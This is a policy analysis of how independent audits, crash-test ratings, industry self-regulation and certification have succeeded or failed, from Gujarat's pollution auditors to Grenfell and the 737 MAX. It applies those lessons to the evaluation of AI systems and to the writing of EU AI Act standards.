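Every reformed factory received the whole package, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecking. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors can benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody rechecks their readings. If a regulator assigns auditors but leaves the fee open, the fee may not cover the cost of taking any measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or give part of it back to the client.

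Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, and the number of audit firms working under the reform rose from 18 to 27, so the bonus may not explain the whole jump.

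Weaker evidence suggests that rechecks mattered too. Under the old system, auditors whose clients the colleges had recently visited went on to report more accurately, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their reports.

A government that used random assignment alone to stop auditor shopping among AI verifiers could not count on getting Gujarat's results. The trial was also too short to show whether the full package keeps working. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges checking the auditors might eventually collude with them. They estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory, but call these figures far from definitive.

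### Bias that auditors do not notice

An auditor in Gujarat who hadn't taken a measurement presumably knew that the reported figure was false. Auditors can also favour a client in good faith. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by giving 139 professional auditors from a large American accounting firm five hypothetical problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 percent of the time and the second group 21 percent (p = 0.037).

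The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting, and those working for the company again leaned in its favour. This second result is harder to interpret because the paper gives a p-value of 0.081, which would not normally count as significant, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.046.

All the participants had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably made them warier than usual. A line of text about who had hired them is also a much weaker influence than a client they have worked with for years. But a real audit carries legal liability that might restrain them. The 8-point difference is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias in practice.

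Two further experiments tested whether people can set such a bias aside when they have a reason to. Each split 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, in which a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company and each had an adviser. The advisers then told the experimenters privately what they thought the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

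The advisers knew that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. On average, sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimate by $0.89 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these perceived effects account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap.

The form of payment made no detectable difference to the private estimates, whether advisers received a flat fee, a share of the client's result or the prospect of future business. In the last experiment, every adviser received the same flat fee and the gap was still $5.2 million. Advisers who never met their clients seemed less biased than the others, but the experiment had only 56 advisers, so this could have been chance.

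The advisers had first taken one side in a negotiation, which an auditor isn't supposed to do, and the bonus was only a few dollars. The results therefore apply most directly to a reviewer who also works as a company's consultant, but they suggest that paying auditors from a central fund would not be enough if the auditors still thought of the company as their client. Gujarat's auditors did change their reports sharply when the rules changed, but a pollution reading leaves little room for interpretation, much less than a judgment about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate.

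### Factory inspections for global brands

Audit records cover far more cases than an experiment can, although nobody assigned the auditors or the payment arrangements at random. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all the audits, checking whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on issues such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Each factory was audited at least twice, so the researchers could compare results at the same factory under different auditors and payment arrangements.

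An average audit reported 6.5 violations. The table shows how that number changed with features of the audit, after statistical adjustment for the others.

| Feature of the audit | Change in reported violations |
| --- | --- |
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Team included someone who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
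| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 0.14 more |

Teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though the increase shrank with each additional year. Postgraduate degrees had no detectable effect. Auditors found slightly more violations in unannounced audits than in announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

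In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements showed which reports were false. Short and colleagues had no such check, so they could count the violations auditors reported but not how many existed. An auditor who lists more violations may be more thorough or just fussier. Their analysis adjusts for fixed differences between factories and for the tendency of successive audits to find fewer problems, but a factory could still have improved around the time it started paying. However, staff at the auditing company said that buyers nearly always decided who would pay, and that a factory's record did not drive the decision.

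When the factory paid, auditors reported about 8 percent fewer violations. The distortion was much larger in Gujarat, where auditors hid roughly two-thirds of violations. One plausible reason for the difference is that the buyers usually decided both which factories to audit and who paid, so a factory that covered the fee gained less power over the auditor.

Auditors can make disastrous mistakes even when average effects are small. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows that violated the standard.

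The researchers recommend regularly changing the individual auditors who visit a factory. Gujarat's old system required factories to change audit firms after three years, but it still failed. Rotation probably does little good if the company can choose a lenient replacement.

### Car inspections in New York

Customers can also corrupt an inspection without controlling the fee. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private garages and other testing stations in New York State, where rules limited what stations could charge. Most stations also serviced and repaired cars. A driver whose car passed might come back for years of other work, so leniency could be profitable even with limited test fees.

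Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Pass rates rose with each additional competitor up to about the sixth, though by less each time. New stations were especially likely to respond to competition with leniency, presumably because they started with few customers, while stations with loyal customers responded less.

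Bennett and colleagues think it very unlikely that places with many stations had higher pass rates because their cars were newer or better maintained. Part of their evidence comes from a change in how the tests worked. Cars built before 1996 had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could fake by temporarily adjusting the engine or testing a different car. For newer cars, stations read fault codes from the car's own computer. Competition raised pass rates significantly more for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate. If cars in areas with many stations were just cleaner, the effect would have no clear reason to depend on the type of test.

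Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Those figures cover fraud from every cause, so they don't measure the effect of competition.

New York's experience makes it doubtful that fixing an auditor's fee would achieve much if companies could still choose the auditor. But competition between reviewers need not always lead to misconduct. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction. AI evaluators could specialise in particular dangers, and some may care a great deal about them, so they may resist pressure better than garages do.

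### From pollution limits to AI thresholds

The Gujarat trial and all the audit records concern compliance with requirements that someone other than the auditors had set. In Gujarat, the auditors' job was to report whether chimney gas contained more than 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and it did not include judging whether that limit was safe. The reform improved these checks, but it provides no evidence that an auditor who thought the limit too weak could have got it changed.

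US regulators could make hair-dryer protection mandatory partly because most dryers already had it. A regulator in Gujarat who relied on the auditors would have believed that 93 percent of factories met the particle limit, when only about 41 percent did. False reports like these can make a poorly followed standard look like a successful norm. Accurate reports would correct the record, but some people could respond by demanding stricter enforcement and others by demanding a looser limit.

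The questions of who chooses the reviewer, who pays and who rechecks the work apply fairly directly to AI. A public body or an industry fund could assign evaluators and pay them enough to cover proper testing. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, without the first team knowing in advance which ones.

Frontier AI has few developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would allow fewer possible pairings than it did in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Learning how a company's systems work is also expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about a client, but the supply-chain records suggest that familiarity can also weaken audits.

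Enforcement matters as much for AI as for pollution. Gujarat's dirtiest factories had reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. If an accurate report about a dangerous model had no consequences for the company, there would be little reason to expect it to behave differently.

Measurement would be the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI. Pollutants have agreed units, and the auditors and colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. When the auditors' readings differed widely from the colleges' and on average favoured the factory, cheating was a reasonable explanation. Two competent teams testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities can honestly disagree because one wrote better prompts, gave the model better tools or spent longer trying to make it fail. Requiring both teams to run the same test would remove much of that disagreement,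 but they would then agree even if the test measured the wrong thing.

An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's could make this problem worse. Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement, which works when that measurement is close to the truth. An AI evaluator paid on the same terms would earn most by running the tests the checkers were likely to run, and could lose money by finding a danger the checkers had missed.

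## Other industries where outside review raised, or failed to raise, the standard

Gujarat's auditors measured chimney gas against a limit they had no power to change. Following an industry for years helps show how a limit changes, or how it survives long after someone has shown it to be too weak. Outsiders had very different chances to contest the standards for European cars, American chemical plants, the cladding on London's Grenfell Tower and Boeing's 737 MAX airliner.

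### Crash tests that carmakers could not veto

Until 1997, carmakers had to meet only basic legal crash tests, according to Parkers' *Crash test video shows how car safety has improved in 20 years*. These tests were pass-or-fail, so buyers couldn't tell which of two legal cars would protect them better. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) began as a British government project and later won the backing of other European governments. It devised a harder test and awarded each car up to four stars.

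In the frontal test, the car hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h in the legal test that the EU was about to introduce. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the car had to absorb about 31 percent more energy. In the side test, according to the AA, a British motoring organisation, a trolley carrying a deformable barrier hit the driver's door at 30 mph.

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped selling it a few months later, although it was an old design that Rover would probably have dropped soon anyway.

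Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass, as the AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) recounts, and that no car could ever earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997). Five months is far too short to design a car, so the S40's score is poor evidence that Euro NCAP had changed anything by then. But it did disprove the claim of impossibility, much as the CPSC's circuit interrupter had done for hair dryers.

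Renault is a better example of Euro NCAP's influence. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the Laguna's three stars disappointed the company, which made safety a priority for later models. By the time the next Laguna arrived in 2001, Euro NCAP had raised the maximum to five stars, and the car earned all of them. A commentator in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* credits Renault as the first to understand that cars needed better head protection in side impacts and seatbelts that caused fewer chest injuries.

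Euro NCAP could also make its tests harder without anyone else's agreement. After it added a sideways crash into a pole, Volvo commissioned the test for its S70 to show that the car's head-protecting airbag would pass, and Euro NCAP raised the car's rating from three stars to four. Legislation often came later. Euro NCAP began scoring automatic emergency braking in 2014, and the EU made it compulsory for new types of car from 2022. That sequence is consistent with the ratings having influenced the law, though the EU also had its own research on the technology's expected benefits.

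Euro NCAP's review was hard for carmakers to resist because the programme wrote its own test and published the results whether or not the maker liked them. It could also test a car without the maker's consent by buying one from a dealer. Makers can pay for tests of their own cars, but the programme still seeks to choose the vehicle itself. The people who read the scores would also be riding in the cars.

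Pedestrians lacked the leverage that car buyers had over manufacturers, because they don't choose which cars other people drive. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* notes that no vehicle in the early tests scored more than two points for pedestrian protection. The EU eventually legislated on pedestrian protection in 2003. Published safety scores for AI systems may likewise do little for people who aren't customers.

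The main objection to crash ratings is that makers design for the test instead of for real crashes. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier, and makers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Some makers had evidently reinforced the side that the institute was testing.

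The institute responded by rating the passenger's side too. This approach can work if the tester can keep changing the test and finds the gap before too many people rely on the old score. The earlier rating still had some value, because drivers were safer in those cars.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created its own standard, Responsible Care, and made participation a condition of membership.

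The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes prescribed practices without setting required results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could, in principle, comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for falling short.

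Outsiders had no role in this process, but they did have data, because federal law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987 and the government published the figures. King and Lenox used them to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how small a spill the law required companies to report. A pound of arsenic, with a threshold of one pound, therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored every plant by the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

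Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than others in their sector, and they improved more slowly afterwards. But the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies or plants. They therefore advise caution about saying the programme did harm, and are more confident that it did no good. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It also improved faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. Responsible Care may have drawn attention to non-members and so put them under more pressure to clean up.

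The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with a longer record, covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that affected a company's decision to join but had no direct effect on the plant being studied. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make membership cheaper or more useful for Dow. If Dow then joined, its Louisiana plant would be in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey would not itself have made that plant cleaner.

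They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this is equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The estimate is unreliable if companies carry cleaner methods from one plant to another, for example if Dow learned something in New Jersey and applied it in Louisiana. The size of the effect is also unstable. In the draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, the average effect was mostly indistinguishable from zero, with increases of 7 to 9 percent in some versions. None of this work suggests that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

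Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership did reduce accidents, by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even with the smaller figure, they estimate savings of $180 million a year.

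A plausible reason the same programme reduced accidents but not emissions is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract less notice. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to others in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry formed a self-regulatory body. Much of the point of Responsible Care was to protect members from each other's bad publicity, which an industry can do without reducing its emissions.

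### What certification added

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete it by the end of 2007. King later wrote, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. When the Duke Chronicle covered the findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modernised management system had already replaced the old codes. There is therefore some testimony linking the outside findings to the change, but it comes from one of the researchers.

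Making certification compulsory seems to have done little. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, comparing members with non-members before and after the change. They found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. A modest improvement could have gone undetected, but a dramatic one would probably have shown up.

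An obvious explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification required companies to have a system for setting, assessing and meeting environmental goals, but did not set the goals itself. An auditor could confirm that a company had a plan for reducing emissions, with someone in charge of it and a yearly review, even if emissions stayed the same. In Gujarat, the law set a numerical limit, so an honest audit could show whether companies were meeting it.

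By 2002 the programme also had less to add, because government rules covered 75 percent of the activities in its original codes, up from 13 percent in 1988. Vidovic and colleagues report that companies had begun to distance themselves from Responsible Care because, once they had adopted its practices, it offered no way to show further progress.

### Grenfell Tower and the Class 0 rating

On 14 June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, identifies the panels on the outside walls as the main reason the flames spread so fast. Each panel had 3 mm of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two 0.5 mm sheets of aluminium.

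The benchmark for such panels was Class 0, a British fire rating that government guidance accepted for the outside surfaces of tall buildings. To earn it, a material had to pass two laboratory tests on small samples. One measured how far flame spread across the surface. The other measured how much heat the sample gave off, on an index that had to stay below 12 overall and below 6 in the first few minutes. The aluminium could shield the plastic behind it in a small, flat sample, but panels on a building have cut edges and joints, and the cavity behind them can act as a chimney.

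The government learned early that the rating could mislead. After a cladding fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either be entirely non-combustible or pass full-scale tests, and warned against waiting for a fire that killed many people before acting. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the national centre for building science until the government privatised it in 1997, ran a series of large tests for the government. One test used aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. Civil Service World's *Grenfell Inquiry* reports that the flames were 20 metres high within five minutes, and that staff stopped the test because it was too dangerous to continue.

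Those panels had a Class 0 rating, so the result clearly showed that the benchmark didn't measure what people thought it measured. Yet BRE's report, which reached officials in September 2002, was mild. Inside Housing's *Catastrophic fire test in 2002 meant government should have had no doubt* quotes its conclusion that the material satisfied Class 0 but "proved to be one of the worst performing products", and that the issues "require further consideration". According to BBC News' *Grenfell Tower*, a BRE witness told the inquiry that BRE had passed on the results to alert the government. The results were not made public until after the Grenfell fire, so architects, fire engineers and residents could not use them to raise objections.

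BRE's position may have made it less inclined to press the point. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* explains that since privatisation BRE had depended on commercial clients and had to bid for government research. It would also be paid to run the large-scale tests it had proposed for deciding which walls were safe. But officials, not BRE, controlled the guidance, and they left Class 0 in place. After a fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people in 2009, the coroner asked the government in 2013 to review its fire guidance, but it had not finished doing so when Grenfell burned.

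### How the manufacturer used its test results

Arconic, which made the Grenfell panels in France, had better information than the government. It relied on Class 0 to sell the panels in Britain, but the Class 0 result was from 1997 and was for Reynobond 160 PE, an earlier product with a different plastic core and different coatings. The panels on Grenfell were Reynobond 55 PE. The laboratory had stated in its report that the results applied only to the samples it tested.

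In July 2006 Colin Southgate, Arconic's British sales representative, admitted in writing to senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates for products other than the ones they were buying, to see whether that would satisfy them. He worried that the company was misleading the market. Arconic then had two other panels tested, but it does not appear to have arranged a British test of Reynobond 55 PE, although it knew that British builders almost always bought panels with a polyethylene core.

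It did have European results for that product. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the panel in the two forms builders used, riveted flat and folded into a box-like "cassette" hung on rails. The cassettes, which were the form used at Grenfell, did far worse. In the overview to its final report, the inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the extent of the danger from the market. Claude Wehrle, the Arconic employee whose evidence mattered most, declined to appear, citing a French law that restricts giving commercial information to foreign proceedings. The inquiry could not compel witnesses who lived abroad, and it got many of the documents only because the police obtained them.

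Most people who chose the cladding saw a certificate rather than either set of results. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, issued the certificate for Reynobond 55 PE in January 2008. Arconic sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor, in April 2014 to support using the panels on tower exteriors, and Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. The inquiry describes certificates like this as "a powerful marketing tool". Its panel criticised the BBA for failing to manage the conflict between winning customers and examining their products rigorously, a conflict the credit rating agencies also faced.

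The insulation behind the panels has a similar history, but the testing body, BRE, was more directly involved in the failure. In 2014 the manufacturer Celotex had BRE run a large-scale test on a wall system containing its insulation. The system included fire-resistant boards at critical points, which the test report did not mention, and the inquiry's panel found that BRE staff had been complicit. A full-scale test is a better measure than Class 0, but this one didn't help much because the wall that passed was different from the wall on sale.

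Class 0 was arguably not the real standard, because the law itself required external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The inquiry found that Grenfell's walls broke that requirement. After the fire, the government also argued that a separate clause of its guidance, about "filler" material in tall buildings, had already ruled out such panels. That may be right, but many in the industry read the guidance differently, and officials who knew this did not correct them. The law's demanding requirement gave little protection once designers, contractors and certifiers had accepted an easier test as proof that they had met it.

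The fire finally prompted the government to change the benchmark. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the external walls of new high-rise flats in England. It did not remove the old British reaction-to-fire classes, including Class 0, from its guidance until March 2025, more than 23 years after the BRE test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety requirements for aircraft and decides whether a new aircraft meets them. It has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks. These employees know the aircraft best, but the company whose work they check, such as Boeing, also pays their salaries.

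Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Following FAA guidance, Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

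Foreign regulators were the outsiders with real power in this case. China grounded the aircraft a day after the second crash and European authorities soon followed, but the FAA did not do so until March 13. Later that year, the US accident investigation agency in effect conducted an adequacy review when it recommended that the FAA reconsider its assumptions about how pilots respond when several alarms sound at once.

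In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them and must disclose more about systems like MCAS. The FAA also took over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each 737 MAX, and began sharing that work with Boeing again only in September 2025.

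### Comparing the four

| Case | Who set the benchmark | Who could contest it | What outsiders knew | What changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euro NCAP | A publicly backed test programme | Anyone able to buy and crash a car | Published scores for each model | Ratings, competition and later law |
| Responsible Care | The trade association | Researchers, but only from outside | Public emissions data | Criticism and new management, which added certification but no emissions target |
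| Class 0 | Government guidance | Parliament, coroners, testing bodies | Little, because the 2001 results were confidential | A fire that killed 72 people |
| 737 MAX | The FAA, with Boeing's staff doing much of the checking | Foreign regulators and accident investigators | Little before the first crash | Two crashes and a law |

Secrecy stands out in the two disasters, but openness alone wasn't enough to raise the standard. Researchers could show from public data that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution, and the association responded by hiring auditors to check paperwork. At Grenfell, the government had the crucial evidence and the authority to act on it, but did nothing for years. Euro NCAP's published scores put pressure on carmakers because a bad score could reduce a carmaker's sales within months.

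AI is only partly like the car market. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but the company can later change the model without changing its name, and outsiders need the company's consent to examine an unreleased one. Evaluators placed inside AI companies would see more, but Boeing's authorised employees also saw a great deal, so access alone may not be enough. It also matters who can remove an evaluator and whom they must tell about a bad result.

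The four cases can't show how often outside review succeeds. If a weak benchmark never contributes to a serious fire, there is no inquiry into it, so we can't say how many confidential warnings turned out not to matter. Euro NCAP is famous because it worked, while consumer tests that buyers ignored get little coverage. Much of Euro NCAP's history also comes from the programme itself, its allies and the motoring press.

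The industries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause. Euro NCAP had its own test, published scores and customers who cared about the result, and we can't tell from its history whether two of the three would have been enough. The studies of Responsible Care are stronger because they compare members with similar companies outside the programme, though they cover a single programme in one country. Hindsight also makes past warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Officials received the 2001 panel test, which now looks like an unmistakable alarm, as one of 14 results in a report that contained no urgent recommendations.

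A different choice of case could have made self-regulation look much better. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that the American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It dealt with far fewer companies, in a market with limited competition, and was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown.

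## Who writes AI standards, and what a certificate shows

British officials could leave Class 0 in place for years because nobody outside government had the power to force a decision on it. More groups have formal powers over the standards that support the EU's AI Act, though company employees still write much of the text. National standards bodies vote on the standards, consumer and worker organisations comment on drafts, and a government that thinks a finished standard is too weak can object.

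### From the Commission's request to legal force

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but the Act doesn't give a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

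In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them. The steps below follow EU Regulation 1025/2012, the AI Act and the associations' own rules.

| Step | Who decides | What others can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
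| Request | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Stakeholder bodies give their views; CEN and CENELEC can decline the request |
| Drafting in JTC 21 | Experts, mostly from national delegations, working by consensus | Stakeholder bodies can attend and propose changes but can't vote |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which comment and vote | Anyone can send comments to a national body |
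| Formal vote | National standards bodies, with weighted votes | Stakeholder bodies can submit an opinion; they and national bodies can appeal within CEN and CENELEC |
| Assessment | The Commission, with help from consultants | Outsiders have no vote |
| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission | A member state or the European Parliament can formally object |
| Presumption of conformity | National authorities apply it | Anyone can complain to an authority about a system; states and Parliament can still object to the standard |

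The stakeholder bodies represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses at European level, and are partly funded by the EU. If the consumers' representative thinks a draft test for recruitment software ignores applicants with disabilities, she can object in the drafting group. The group works by consensus, so the chair has to try to resolve serious objections. But consensus doesn't require unanimity, and if the group disagrees with her, she needs a national delegation to take up the point, since only national bodies vote.

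The formal objection is the closest thing in this system to an adequacy review. To raise one, a member state or the Parliament must explain in detail why the standard doesn't entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then consults experts and can refuse to cite the standard, restrict the citation or withdraw it. A consumer organisation can't start this procedure itself. The procedure also can't fix a weakness in the law, because it only compares the standard with the law's requirements.

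Critics can now read the standards more easily. Standards bodies normally sell their texts, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

The AI Act's rules on checking compliance make the quality of these standards especially important. In areas such as recruitment and credit, most providers check their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, normally need an outside body to check theirs, but they can do it themselves if they apply the harmonised standards in full. A standard that outsiders reviewed once can therefore replace an outside check of a company's system.

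### Who sits on JTC 21

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, sorted 143 members of the committee by employer. It found that 55 percent (about 79 people) worked for companies or consultancies, while 9 percent (about 13) represented civil society.

An employer's name is a rough guide to what someone wants from a standard. A bank that buys AI systems may want strict requirements for its suppliers, and a consultant may have public-sector clients. The count also can't show who attended meetings or whose wording was kept. Defenders of the committee add that companies have much of the technical knowledge, and that votes belong to each country's standards body, not to individual experts.

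National voting only partly addresses the criticism. Companies also sit on the national committees that decide how a country votes, and the experts have settled most of the text before the vote. A large company can send a different specialist to each working group, while a consumer organisation may have one person for all of them.

Better records would help settle the argument. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these organisations develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committee published each comment with its author's employer and the drafters' response, researchers could check whether company proposals succeed more often than others.

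### Late standards and a delayed law

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. A draft that passed the public enquiry could be published without a separate formal vote, which saved time but removed a chance to object. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts.

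The first citation of an AI Act standard came about three and a half years after the request. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, or how a company organises its work. A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing and monitoring. The provider doesn't get that presumption for accuracy or data quality, which other articles cover.

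Meanwhile, the EU postponed the law's duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force six days before the original date. The regulation also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the regulation's recitals attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities.

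The Commission first proposed that these duties start once standards and other support were available, with the same two dates as the latest possible start. Under that plan, slow drafting could have delayed the duties. Companies that expected compliance to be expensive would have had a reason to prolong the drafting, although this doesn't mean that any of them did. The final Omnibus removes that incentive by fixing the dates. This may create pressure to accept a poor draft as December 2027 approaches, but the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in some cases when standards are late or inadequate.

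For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that goes on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could release recruitment software for private employers in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it didn't significantly change the design.

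These standards are for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can currently meet by following the EU's Code of Practice.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, without waiting for European standards. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate will cover, assesses their risks and their effects on people, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

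A certifier first reviews the documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. It returns for shorter audits every year and repeats the full assessment after three years.

Suppose two companies sell software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One accepts missing 2 percent of melanomas and the other accepts 10 percent. Both test their software, record the results and investigate whenever they exceed their own limit. Both can earn a certificate, and a hospital comparing the certificates would see no difference. But if the first company stopped testing, it could lose its certificate while the second kept its own.

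The certificate is still useful to the hospital because it shows that someone is responsible for the software, that the company has considered possible harms and that it has a procedure for dealing with problems. But certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also covered management systems, and researchers found no discernible effect on emissions.

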